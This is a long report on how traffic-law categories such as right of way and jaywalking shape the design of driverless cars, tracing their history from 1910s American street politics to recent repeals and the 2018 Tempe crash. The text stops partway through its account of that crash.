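# Who Belongs in the Street: Traffic-Law Categories in the Objectives of Autonomous Vehicles

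## How a driverless car decides, and what traffic law asks of drivers and walkers

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle with no human doing the driving. Several companies run such vehicles as taxis, mostly on city streets, among them Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (2026), reported that Waymo's fleet was back mainly on local roads after California regulators barred it from the state's freeways. People on foot use the same streets. Traffic law gives some of them the right of way, so that drivers must let them go first, and requires others to wait for the cars. In the United States, motorists, walkers and city officials fought over this division in the early twentieth century. Driverless cars reopen the question because somebody has to decide how the software should treat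 a person who, by law, ought to have waited.

Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb between two parked cars, halfway along a city block, at eleven at night. The speed limit is 30 mph, and an empty driverless taxi is approaching from her left. She steps out to cross. Whether the taxi hits her depends a good deal on what its software did while she was still standing at the kerb. At 30 mph, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared) travels about 20 metres before it stops. At 20 mph it travels about 10.

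Some such crossings end in crashes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing at night in Tempe, Arizona. In January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in Santa Monica, according to the federal crash investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

### From sensors to steering

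Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the sequence of steps the company's system follows. One component combines signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and their attributes. Another predicts what other road users will do and generates possible trajectories for the car. A separate layer of software checks the chosen trajectory before the car follows it.

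Legal ideas can have little influence on detection, the step at which the system registers that something is standing at the kerb. A winter coat reflects laser light the same way at a crosswalk as in the middle of a block.

The system classifies the object as a pedestrian and places her on a stored map, which has its own categories. Waymo's map includes sidewalks, traffic lights and crosswalks, according to the company's public-education page, Let's Talk Autonomous Driving's *Everyone Should Feel Safe Crossing the Road*. Pedestrians have the right of way in a crosswalk, subject to signals, and at many intersections the law extends the sidewalk across the road as a crosswalk even if no paint marks it. A camera cannot detect an unmarked crosswalk directly, so someone has to put it on the map or train a model to infer it.

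Brad Templeton, an engineer who advised Google's early car project, counted about ten classes of road space in 4brad's *On crosswalks and safety driver interventions for robocars* (2018). They range from a crosswalk with a crossing guard, through places where a walker may cross but must yield, to fenced roads and freeways. Templeton also recalled riding in an early Google car that stopped at a crosswalk because of a five-foot rectangular sign at its entrance. The lidar of the time could not distinguish the sign from a motionless person, and the safety driver had to take over. The same sign halfway along the block presumably would not have delayed the car.

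In the prediction step, the system estimates what the woman will do next. According to Waymo's public-education page, the system forecasts whether a person will stay on the sidewalk or cross, and can even predict when someone will probably "jaywalk". Jaywalking means crossing where or when traffic law forbids it or makes the pedestrian yield, and the word began as an insult. The category may be sound for forecasting, since people do behave differently at crosswalks. On 4brad, Templeton gave that difference, more than the law itself, as the reason a driverless car should slow for someone waiting at a crosswalk but not for everyone standing mid-block. Templeton acknowledged that "there will be higher risk for those crossing outside of crosswalks."

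A forecast can become an assumption, though. Engineers must decide which behaviour the car has to allow for, usually called reasonably foreseeable behaviour, and which it may ignore. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe distance, proper response and responsibility for a crash, makes such assumptions explicit.

The planner, the next part of the system, chooses the vehicle's path and speed. A simplified example shows how a map label can change the driving. Suppose the planner adds up the expected penalties for each plan and picks the plan with the lowest total. Slowing early carries a penalty of 1 for delay, and a dangerous conflict with a pedestrian carries a penalty of 50. If the system gives the woman a 1% chance of stepping out, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so the car keeps its speed. If she is at a crosswalk, where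 the predicted chance is 30%, the expected penalty rises to 15 and the car slows, even though the calculation includes no right-of-way rule.

An engineer could also write the law into the costs. Suppose two people each have a 1.5% chance of stepping out, but only one is at a crosswalk, and the planner adds a penalty of 50 for failing to yield at crosswalks. Keeping speed now costs 1.5 for the person at the crosswalk and 0.75 for the other, so the car slows only for the person at the crosswalk, although the danger is the same. (The numbers are invented, and a real planner weighs many more factors.) In this report, "priority" means right of way written into a planner this way, as a label for whose route comes first. Anyone with enough recordings can check a forecast against what pedestrians do, whereas the extra penalty expresses a choice about whom to slow for.

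The final check applies traffic law explicitly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Such requirements are part of a behaviour specification, a statement in words, formulas or scores of how the vehicle should drive.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such a network may contain no identifiable crosswalk label. It could still learn to treat people at crosswalks differently from people crossing elsewhere, if the human drivers in its training recordings slow for the first group and drive on past the second. Finding out would require testing how the car behaves, since reading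 the code would reveal little. This is partly true of Waymo as well, which has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

### Training and release

The taxi's developers settled much of what it does on that street months earlier. Waymo trains its driving models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the software practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A second AI system, the Critic, checks recorded and simulated driving for faults. Waymo says it checks for compliance with traffic law, as well as safety, smooth progress and comfortable braking. Flagged incidents are then turned into training examples of better driving. If the Critic does not count passing a waiting woman at 30 mph as a fault, this process does not specifically train the car to stop doing it.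 Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its recorded human driving, so the system learns more and more from its own driving.

Before release, Waymo compares its car with a simulated human driver. Waymo (2026) introduced this model, called ReD (Reference Driver), which it built with researchers at TU Delft. ReD revises its estimates of other people's intentions as a scene develops, and then brakes, swerves or does both. It is meant to represent what one can reasonably expect of a "careful and competent" human driver. That phrase sounds like a legal standard, and applying it takes the same sort of judgement. ReD can model a driver who acts early to avoid a conflict, so somebody has to decide whether a careful driver slows down for a person standing mid-block at night, and the standard the car must meet depends on that decision.

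Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require a manufacturer of light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial deployment. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that hardware, software and operations are safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

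### The law on that street

Right-of-way rules, the duty of care, and liability for injuries all apply to the woman and the taxi. The main example is California, where Waymo operates.

**Right of way** is the legal rule that says which of two road users must yield to the other. To yield means to let the other go first, according to the instruction read to California juries, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023). Outside a crosswalk, a pedestrian must yield to all vehicles "so near as to constitute an immediate hazard", under section 21954 in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. At a corner, the driver must yield to the pedestrian, whether or not the crosswalk is painted, but even in a crosswalk a pedestrian may not suddenly step into the path of a vehicle that is too close, according to the companion section on FindLaw.

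The mid-block section does not forbid the woman to cross. If the taxi is 150 metres away when she steps out, she probably does not have to yield to it, unless another rule bars walkers from that stretch of road. Her legal category depends on how near the car is and, in practice, on its speed, which the planner controls. A faster car is an immediate hazard from further away. Police may stop her for failing to yield only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision.

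These rules were made for drivers, but the taxi has no human driver. FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 28* counts the engaged ADS as the driver for purposes of traffic law. The vehicle must be capable of complying with all the state's traffic laws, and whoever certifies this to the state may be cited if it fails to comply, under Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*. In California, since 1 July 2026, a police officer who observes an alleged violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to pass it to the state, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies therefore have a direct reason to build traffic rules into their cars. The pressure is uneven, because a taxi can draw a notice for failing to yield at a crosswalk but breaks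 no right-of-way rule if it keeps to 30 mph past a woman waiting mid-block.

The **duty of care**, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, covers part of that gap. It applies whoever has the right of way, and section 21954 expressly preserves it for drivers. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) requires drivers to keep a lookout and control their vehicle's speed. It cites a 1931 ruling that even a driver within the speed limit must anticipate people "at any point of the street". However, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 411. Reliance on Good Conduct of Others* (2025) allows everyone to expect others to use reasonable care and obey the law, unless one "knows, or should know" that they will not. This is close to a rule for the prediction step, but it is not obvious how to apply "should know" to a machine that monitors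 every direction at once and may have been tracking the woman since before she reached the kerb.

In Illinois, drivers must exercise due care toward any pedestrian, regardless of the state's other traffic rules, and must take "proper precaution" when they see a child or an obviously confused or intoxicated person (Illinois General Assembly, *Drivers to exercise due care*). An ADS that labels everyone on foot "pedestrian" could not apply the second requirement. Hong Kong's official advice is that drivers must take care "even if the pedestrians are jaywalking" (Hong Kong Transport Department, *Pedestrians*).

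In *Why road rules should be rewritten to put walking first*, the transport scholar David Levinson (2019) found the New South Wales road rules lopsided because they spell out the pedestrian's duty to avoid danger but not the driver's general duty to avoid hitting people, which comes from negligence law. An engineer who coded only the road rules would leave out the driver's duty.

**Liability** decides who pays after a crash. In most American cases the injured person must show that someone was careless, and breaking a traffic statute can itself count as carelessness. Strict liability would make the company pay without that proof. Under comparative fault, a court reduces the damages by the injured person's own share of the blame, so the woman's position mid-block can cost her money as well as put her in danger. Texas's transport department warns walkers in *Pedestrian safety* that if a car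 hits them while they are jaywalking, "the driver may not be liable". Blame also matters to engineers, because a company that counts only at-fault collisions, meaning those that a legal or scoring rule attributes to the vehicle, will take less notice of the others.

### The argument in four premises

Critics of driverless cars could assemble these pieces into a single argument:

1. The categories that sort people in the street came out of a political contest.
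2. The specifications of driverless vehicles, and the liability rules around them, contain those categories.
3. Containing them puts more risk on pedestrians than a feasible alternative would.
4. That allocation of risk is not justified.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. The categories could have a thoroughly political past and still be absent from a planner that works only with distances, speeds and the chance of a collision. A planner could contain a crosswalk label without leaving anyone worse off, if the label only improves its forecasts and the car brakes for anyone who steps out. Pedestrians could bear more risk and the arrangement could still be fair, perhaps because a safe crossing was close by or because the alternative would have slowed everyone's journey for very little gain. A political origin does not condemn a rule, since most traffic rules have one, but it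 does make the categories harder to defend as plain facts about streets.

The third premise depends on what "feasible" means. A risk shift is a change in design or law that leaves pedestrians bearing more danger, cost or blame than under a stated alternative, so its size depends on the alternative chosen. Levinson proposed that drivers give way to pedestrians at every intersection without signals, and that after a collision the driver should have to show that giving way was impossible. On 4brad, Templeton attributes a far stricter standard to Adriano Alessandrini, of the European project CityMobil2, under which a car should always go slowly enough to stop for a bicycle emerging from behind a building. Templeton reckoned that this would hold cars to about 5 mph on most streets, and called it "very extreme". Almost any driverless car puts extra risk on pedestrians by that standard, though the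 same car might reduce their risk compared with the human drivers already on the road.

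## Right of way: how American streets were reassigned to vehicles

The claim that today's street categories came out of a political contest rests largely on the work of Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia. In *Street Rivals* (2007), Norton argued that Americans had to change their minds about what a city street was for before engineers could rebuild it for cars. In 1910 most city people, including many motorists, thought of the street as a public space open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. By 1930 most agreed, if sometimes grudgingly, that it was chiefly for motor vehicles and that people on foot could enter it only under restrictions. Norton's book *Fighting Traffic* (2008) expanded the argument and attributed the change mainly to a deliberate effort by carmakers, dealers, motor clubs and allied businesses, which called themselves "motordom".

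### Equal rights in the roadway

Under the older common law (judge-made law), all travellers had a right to the street, and nobody could use it in a way that harmed anyone else's right. Norton, in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, cites a traffic survey for the Chicago Association of Commerce. Its author found in 1926 that pedestrians could legally use any part of any roadway at any time.

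Drivers and pedestrians had equal rights to the street, but drivers had greater duties because cars were much more dangerous. New York's Court of Appeals observed in 1913 that the "great size and weight" of automobiles could make them a serious danger. In 1923, a judge in New York City's traffic court said that driving was a privilege, which the state could restrict or withdraw. In 1921, an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Juries also tended to side against motorists. A safety expert said in 1923 that the average juryman's policy was "to make the automobile owner pay, irrespective of responsibility".

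Lawmakers also tried to keep cars slow. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 mph, and by 1919 Indiana had raised its limit only from 8 mph to 10. Police could hardly enforce these limits, but a driver who obeyed them would have lost most of what made a car worth buying, its ability to keep up a higher speed than a horse.

Much of Norton's evidence about public opinion comes from newspaper letters, editorials and judges' remarks in court. These sources are good evidence that respectable people thought walkers belonged in the street, but weaker evidence of how many thought so.

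### Child deaths and the Cincinnati vote

Norton estimated that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under 18, according to the University of Virginia (2006). Dukes recounted in the radio documentary *The Modern Moloch* that cities held parades and put up monuments for the dead children, and that the children's mothers received a white star. A 1923 St. Louis newspaper cartoon showed a driver kneeling before a car's grille and offering it a bowl of children's bodies.

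Many people wanted cars to have a governor, a mechanical device that would stop them from exceeding a set speed. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them. The chiefs suggested limits averaging about 35 mph. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for an ordinance that would have required a device to shut off the engine at 25 mph.

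The city's automotive businesses ran a large, well-funded campaign against the ordinance, and voters rejected it, by seven to one according to a newspaper headline that Norton cites. For Norton, the episode matters because it frightened the industry into organising. Motordom concluded that it would have to win a rightful place for cars in cities and make pedestrians responsible for their own safety. But the vote is also the closest thing to an opinion poll in Norton's evidence, and it went heavily against slowing cars down. The industry's money may explain part of that margin, but probably not all of it, since some voters drove and others no doubt hoped to.

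### Kansas City and the word "jaywalker"

Pedestrian control had started earlier, in Kansas City, Missouri. The city's ordinance prohibited people from crossing anywhere except at regulated crosswalks, with fines of $5 to $50. KCUR's *Kansas City invented the crime of 'jaywalking'* (2026) dates it to 1911 and the first arrest to 25 January 1912, when police caught a man named Samuel Hebel at the corner of 10th and Main. (Press reports from the spring of 1912 treat the law as brand new, which is why many accounts give 1912 as its date.)

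Kansas City was trying to reduce deaths, but Norton told KCUR that liability was also a concern. Automobile clubs, which represented drivers, insurers and dealers, objected that courts held drivers liable whenever they hit someone. Drivers could not defend themselves by saying that the victim had walked out into the street, because the judge would answer that the victim was entitled to. A law against walking there gave drivers that defence, so right of way was connected to blame after a crash from the start.

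"Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in 1909 that chauffeurs blamed "jay walking" for the harm that their own "joy riding" caused. A Kansas City cartoon of 1911 used the word for people who dawdled on the sidewalk and got in other walkers' way. Kansas City used the word to name the new offence. The trade magazine *Automobile Topics* explained in April 1912 that the council had picked it because residents were proud of their city and hated to look like farmers. *Jaywalkers, Jayhawkers, Jay-Towns and Jays* (2014), by an amateur historian, reprints this article and many others.

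The law did not work well. Some pedestrians told the police to stand aside, and a Kansas City safety expert reported that women had used their parasols on officers. The police relaxed enforcement.

Elsewhere, promoters of pedestrian control ridiculed pedestrians. In Syracuse in December 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit denounced careless walkers as "jay walkers" through a megaphone. Organizers of San Francisco's 1920 safety campaign pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them in front of crowds. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been permissible when traffic was horse-drawn but was now dangerous. New York City distributed 600,000 similar cards in 1923. At a parade there, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

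These campaigns were partly car advertising, but local safety councils, police departments and civic groups also took part, and in the early years many "safety weeks" blamed drivers as well. Motor clubs saw the campaigns as an opportunity. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned colleagues in 1920 that bad publicity could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars, and asked for less attention to speeders and more to jaywalkers. John Hertz, who ran the city's Yellow Cab Company, said in 1922, "We fear the 'jay walker' worse than the anarchist".

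Many people resisted. The *New York Times* called "jay walker" a "truly shocking name" in 1915. Chicago's coroner, Oscar Wolff, insisted that speeding cars caused the accidents, and joined the police chief in a "war on speed". One Michigan couple crossed streets everywhere except at crosswalks and collected about fifteen warning cards. Other critics tried to popularise "jay driver", but it never caught on. This was partly because it had no organised backing and partly because, as Norton notes, a car made its driver too powerful and modern for "jay" to fit.

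After Cincinnati, the effort became national. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented all the major carmakers except Ford, set up an accident news service. Newspapers filled in forms supplied by the chamber, which decided who was to blame and sent back statistics for publication, along with proposals for preventing accidents. George Graham, the manufacturer behind the scheme, said before the first forms came in that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

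Coverage changed quickly. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles using some form of "jaywalker" in all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. In November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, said it had become the fashion to attribute 70% to 90% of accidents to jaywalking. He suspected a "smoke screen" and pointed out that such figures depended on the statistician's viewpoint. Someone who believes that walkers are entitled to the whole roadway will blame the driver for many of the collisions that Graham's office would have blamed on the pedestrian.

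### Los Angeles writes the model

The Los Angeles ordinance of 1925 combined law with publicity and succeeded where Kansas City had struggled. A coalition called the Los Angeles Traffic Commission sponsored it. Electric railways were represented on the commission, but automotive interests dominated, and its president, Paul Hoffman, was Studebaker's top salesman in the region. In 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old finishing a doctorate in municipal government at Harvard, to propose a traffic code. McClintock told the press that the old rule of equal rights "must give way before the requirements of modern transportation".

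Norton told this story more bluntly in an interview with KCUR, saying that a man working for a Studebaker dealer wrote the ordinance, rather than policy experts. The 2007 article is the better guide. The industry chose McClintock to draft the ordinance and knew what it wanted, but he was a trained researcher who had spent that summer observing traffic in cities and hoped to write a code that other places could use.

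The city council passed the ordinance over the mayor's veto, and it took effect in January 1925. On downtown streets, pedestrians had to stay within crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there was no signal, they could halt oncoming traffic by raising a hand.

E. B. Lefferts of the Automobile Club of Southern California organised the publicity. In the week before enforcement began, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks on the new rules. Lefferts wanted police to embarrass people instead of fining them, so officers blew their whistles at anyone who strayed and sent them back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. This avoided angering pedestrians and kept cases away from judges, who might have used common-law precedents to question whether the rules were legal. By the following winter, a reporter found pedestrians obeying the signals and police making arrests.

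The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety then based its Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance of 1927–28 on the Los Angeles ordinance, as Norton explained to Hill (2025) in *Walk*. The Commerce Department officially recommended the model, and motor clubs and the carmakers' chamber promoted it. By late 1930, 23 cities outside California had adopted it in whole or in part, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had put versions into state law.

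The model's drafters left out the raised hand, the only provision that let pedestrians actively claim the road. The omission may have made little practical difference to them. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported that people did not use the right because "no pedestrian believed" the cars would stop.

### How much did the industry cause?

The order of events is one of several pieces of evidence that do not fit a simple story in which the car industry took the streets. Minneapolis and Boston had rules for pedestrians by 1910, though police barely enforced them. Kansas City followed in 1911 or 1912, and Washington, D.C., in 1913, with regulations declaring that roadbeds were "primarily intended for vehicles". The carmakers' national press campaign came a decade later. Motorists and their clubs were active in the earlier period, but so were police officers and officials dealing with crowded corners.

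The conflict was also older than the car. *Jaywalkers, Jayhawkers, Jay-Towns and Jays* reports that the electric trolleys Brooklyn introduced in 1892 killed hundreds of people and provoked a popular uprising that led to some of the first enforced speed limits. The newspapers it reprints also show that early regulation mostly targeted drivers. In 1905 a Los Angeles paper demanded that police suppress the "jay" driver, who cut corners and used whichever side of the street was convenient. In 1907 an Oklahoma paper wrote that officials had dealt with the jay driver and added, "Now get the jay walker." Some cities would probably have regulated walkers eventually even if the car lobby had been weaker, though perhaps on different terms.

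Orderly crossing also had advantages. If people cross at predictable places, drivers know where to look, and a signal gives walkers a gap in traffic that might otherwise never come. It is hard to say how many injuries this prevented. The *Los Angeles Times* reported no injuries just after the 1925 ordinance took effect, and a *Chicago Tribune* headline a year later announced that the city had cut its motor toll and speeded up its traffic. This evidence is thin, because the first report covers a very short period and the *Los Angeles Times* was, in Norton's description, a cheerleader for the car businesses that advertised in it. Any improvement may also have had other causes, since Los Angeles voters had approved money for pedestrian tunnels near schools, and a street can become safer because people have stopped using it. Nor did the benefit always go to walkers. A Washington newspaper praising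 Kansas City's law in June 1912 said its chief advantage was that it made things "much safer for the driver".

Norton acknowledges that other historians give different accounts. Scott Bottles concluded that the public in Los Angeles decided to encourage cars as an alternative to mass transit. Clay McShane emphasised an early alliance between motoring groups and city planners, who wanted to rebuild cities around the car, and documented clashes between motorists and pedestrians in New York. Peter Baldwin found that pedestrians in Hartford, Connecticut, gave up the streets under pressure from new regulations and safety measures. These accounts are partly compatible, since people could have been delighted with their cars and still have lost a right as pedestrians without being asked.

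Norton's own evidence also suggests that cars could have frightened people out of the road without a publicity campaign. Whatever the law said, parents taught their children to look both ways because they feared for them, and Norton concedes that motorists' most persuasive claim to priority was "the physical threat they represented to others". If so, the ordinances partly confirmed a change that fast cars had already caused.

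The premise that the categories came out of a political contest still holds. Norton identifies the organisations that wanted the change, quotes their leaders on why they wanted it, and shows that judges, officials and ordinary people opposed them. The stronger claim that American law would give pedestrians much more today if motordom had not intervened is harder to establish, because it would require a comparison with places where cars arrived in similar numbers but the industry was weak.

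### What a contested origin can prove

People once fought over traffic rules that nobody now wants to change. Police in Omaha, Nebraska, arrested a city councilman named Elsasser for persistently driving on the left and cutting corners. In 1907 he introduced a resolution to stop enforcement of the city's new traffic rules. It passed, and the police did not enforce them for about three years, until the matter reached a court. Keeping to one side of the road is still an excellent rule, and the political fight over it, including a councilman's personal interest in abolishing it, is not evidence of whether it works.

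Unlike the rule to keep right, which places the same burden on every driver and benefits them all, a crossing rule that makes walkers wait for cars burdens one group mostly for the convenience of another. It therefore needs a justification that walkers could accept, such as a lower risk of death.

People at the time had alternatives, such as governors that limited cars to 25 mph, so the danger of cars did not by itself settle who should give way. An interested party also produced many of the statistics used to blame pedestrians, so defending the rule on grounds of safety requires better figures than Graham's. Such figures might exist, in which case the rule could be a good one despite how it came about.

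Coming first does not justify the earlier arrangement either. Children could play in the street when nothing on it moved faster than about 10 mph, but restoring their legal right to play there would not make it safe on a road full of buses.

### The rule as it stands

Most state traffic law now follows the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text that states may copy or adapt. It first appeared in 1926 and has influenced traffic law in nearly every state, according to *Uniform Vehicle Code and Model Traffic Ordinance*. The committee that wrote the code published its last edition in 2000 and suspended operations in 2008. A separate body, the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, has since decided to maintain the rules of the road.

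The code's definition of a crosswalk, which NCUTCD (2021) reproduces, includes unmarked crosswalks at intersections. Anywhere else, such as halfway along a block, a crosswalk exists only where markings on the surface distinctly indicate one.

In Illinois, where no signal is operating, a driver must yield to a pedestrian crossing within a crosswalk, slowing or stopping if necessary, according to Greenville University's *Crosswalks/Pedestrian Crossing*. The driver must yield if the pedestrian is on the driver's half of the road, or is approaching from the other half and is close enough to be in danger. As in California, the pedestrian may not suddenly step out in front of a vehicle that is too close. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *625 ILCS 5/11-1002*, a driver coming up behind a car that has stopped to let someone cross may not overtake it.

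This wording protects people who are already in the road. Someone waiting at the kerb is not yet "crossing the roadway", so on a literal reading the driver has no duty to yield. Vehicles whose software followed the text exactly could keep passing a waiting person indefinitely. California's version also refers to a pedestrian who is crossing, and adds that nobody may unnecessarily stop or delay traffic while in a crosswalk, according to FindLaw.

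Outside crosswalks, vehicles have priority. A local ordinance published on eCode360, which uses the model code's wording, requires anyone crossing elsewhere to go straight across and to "yield the right-of-way to all vehicles upon the roadway". This duty is broader than California's immediate-hazard test. Illinois lets disabled pedestrians cross elsewhere if they physically cannot use the intersection, but they must still yield to all vehicles, according to Justia's *Illinois Vehicle Code* (2005). This applies even when they cannot use the intersection because the city failed to build a usable crossing.

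The due-care clause requires drivers, even when they have the right of way, to take care not to hit anyone on foot and to sound the horn when necessary. Right of way determines who should go first, but it never permits a driver to hit someone who fails to yield. Washington's 1913 rules had the same structure. They gave the roadbed to vehicles, and required pedestrians not to "needlessly interfere" with them and drivers to "exercise all possible care".

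### Who gets the tickets

Police have enforced jaywalking laws unevenly, and this did more than the laws' history to get them changed. In Kansas City, police wrote about 123 jaywalking tickets from 2018 to 2020. Black residents, who make up less than 30% of the population, received 65% of them, according to KCUR's *Free to jaywalk* (2026). Women received 16%.

Other cities show similar gaps. In Jacksonville, Florida, police ticketed Black residents for breaking pedestrian rules at almost three times the rate for white residents, as ProPublica and the *Florida Times-Union* found in 2017. The New York Times (2022) reported that Los Angeles police were 3.7 times as likely to cite Black pedestrians for jaywalking as white ones. A council member quoted in ABC News' *Crossing against the light* said that more than 90% of New York City's jaywalking tickets in one year went to Black and Latino people.

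Comparisons with population cannot show how much of this gap comes from police choosing whom to stop. Black residents might walk more, or live near wide roads with few crossings, and the Jacksonville sheriff's office implied that they broke the law more often. But jaywalking is so common that officers ignore nearly all of it, which leaves them a lot of discretion. If bad crossings explain part of the gap, that doesn't justify the law, since it would then be fining people for living on badly designed streets.

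### Repeal, and what it leaves in place

Virginia was the first state to relax enforcement of its jaywalking law. Since March 2021 its police may not stop someone solely for jaywalking, although it remains illegal, according to Disability Rights California's *Racial Justice, Pedestrian Safety Fuel Jaywalking Debate*. In Nevada, jaywalking was a misdemeanour that could bring six months in jail until June 2021, when the state made it subject to a civil penalty instead.

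Kansas City went further in May 2021, when its council voted unanimously to repeal the ordinance. Police leaders objected, much as the automobile clubs had in 1911, that a driver who had done nothing wrong might hit someone walking carelessly in traffic. City staff replied that other pedestrian laws already covered such a case.

California limited jaywalking enforcement on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2021, saying it might unintentionally increase deaths and serious injuries. He signed a compromise, the Freedom to Walk Act, on 30 September 2022, and it took effect on 1 January 2023. Pedestrians had previously faced fines of up to $250, according to the New York Times' *Soon, Jaywalking Will No Longer Be a Crime in CA* (2022). The act introduced the immediate-danger test that now limits police stops, according to Vote Smart's *Limits Police Enforcement of Prohibition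 on Pedestrian Jaywalking*.

The act kept the rule about who yields, as Streetsblog California's *Freedom to Walk Bill Decriminalizing Jaywalking Is on the Governor's Desk* (2022) pointed out before Newsom signed it. A driverless car that followed California's right-of-way rules in 2022 could have followed the same rules in 2023.

Denver decriminalised jaywalking in January 2023, and New York City did so in October 2024, after Mayor Eric Adams let a council bill become law without signing it. New Yorkers may now cross the street at any point. A spokesperson for the mayor told the Bronx Times that pedestrians can still face civil liability if they cause an accident (*NYC officially decriminalizes jaywalking, ending a 66-year ban that was scarcely enforced*). Removing the threat of a fine helps pedestrians on most days, but civil liability may matter more to them after a crash.

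*How jaywalking laws changed America* (Martin, 2026) describes cities and states as gradually repealing jaywalking laws, but many places keep them. Missouri still has a state prohibition, and Kansas City, Kansas, also prohibits jaywalking. Opponents of repeal mostly cite safety. In recorded testimony to the Washington State Legislature on a 2024 bill, critics said that 60% of traffic deaths over the previous five years had occurred outside crosswalks. That figure alone does not show that crossing outside a crosswalk is more dangerous, because it does not account for how many people cross in each place or how far they would have to walk to reach a crosswalk.

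Washington State has since changed the order of priority on some streets. Under a law enacted on 17 May 2025, cities may designate minor roads as "shared streets", with speed limits as low as 10 mph, and people may walk down the middle of them. Ionescu (2025), in *Washington Passes First US 'Shared Streets' Law*, reported that the law drops the jaywalking rules on those streets. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Senate Bill 5595* (2025), drivers must yield to pedestrians and cyclists, and cyclists must yield to pedestrians. An autonomous vehicle's planner that assumes every mid-block pedestrian should wait would misapply the law there, and the vehicle would need to know which streets the city had designated.

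Britain has moved partway in the same direction nationwide. An earlier text of its official road rules, reproduced in *The Highway Code* (2024), asked everyone to be considerate and applied this "to pedestrians as much as to drivers and riders". The revision of 29 January 2022 introduced a hierarchy of road users, in which those who can do the greatest harm bear the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger to others. Drivers turning at a junction should now give way to people who are crossing, or waiting to cross, the road they are turning into. The Code uses "should" for advice and "must" for legal requirements, but a court may consider a breach of the advice when deciding liability. The revision covers people waiting at the kerb, whom the Illinois wording leaves out. However, someone crossing between junctions gains no priority over approaching traffic and has to rely on drivers' general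 responsibility to take care.

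## The jaywalker: the Tempe crash and what a system expects to see

Changing the law on crossing does not help a pedestrian if the software in an approaching car is not designed to account for people crossing there. An Uber test car whose software had that gap killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Her death is the best-known evidence that the old street categories persist in the software of driverless cars. The federal investigation showed that the category was in the car's software, but it also found several other reasons the car did not stop.

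### The last six seconds

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet to the north and 2,700 feet to the south, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The wide median behind her had no-crossing signs, but also brickwork that looked like a footpath. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

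The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

To predict where an object would go, the system first labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then generally assigned the object a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. The system also used the object's tracking history, meaning its previously detected positions, but discarded that history whenever the label changed.

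NTSB reconstructed what the system recorded about Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
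| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

For about four seconds, the system detected the woman moving but did not predict that she would enter the car's lane. Each time it changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no past positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the system predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

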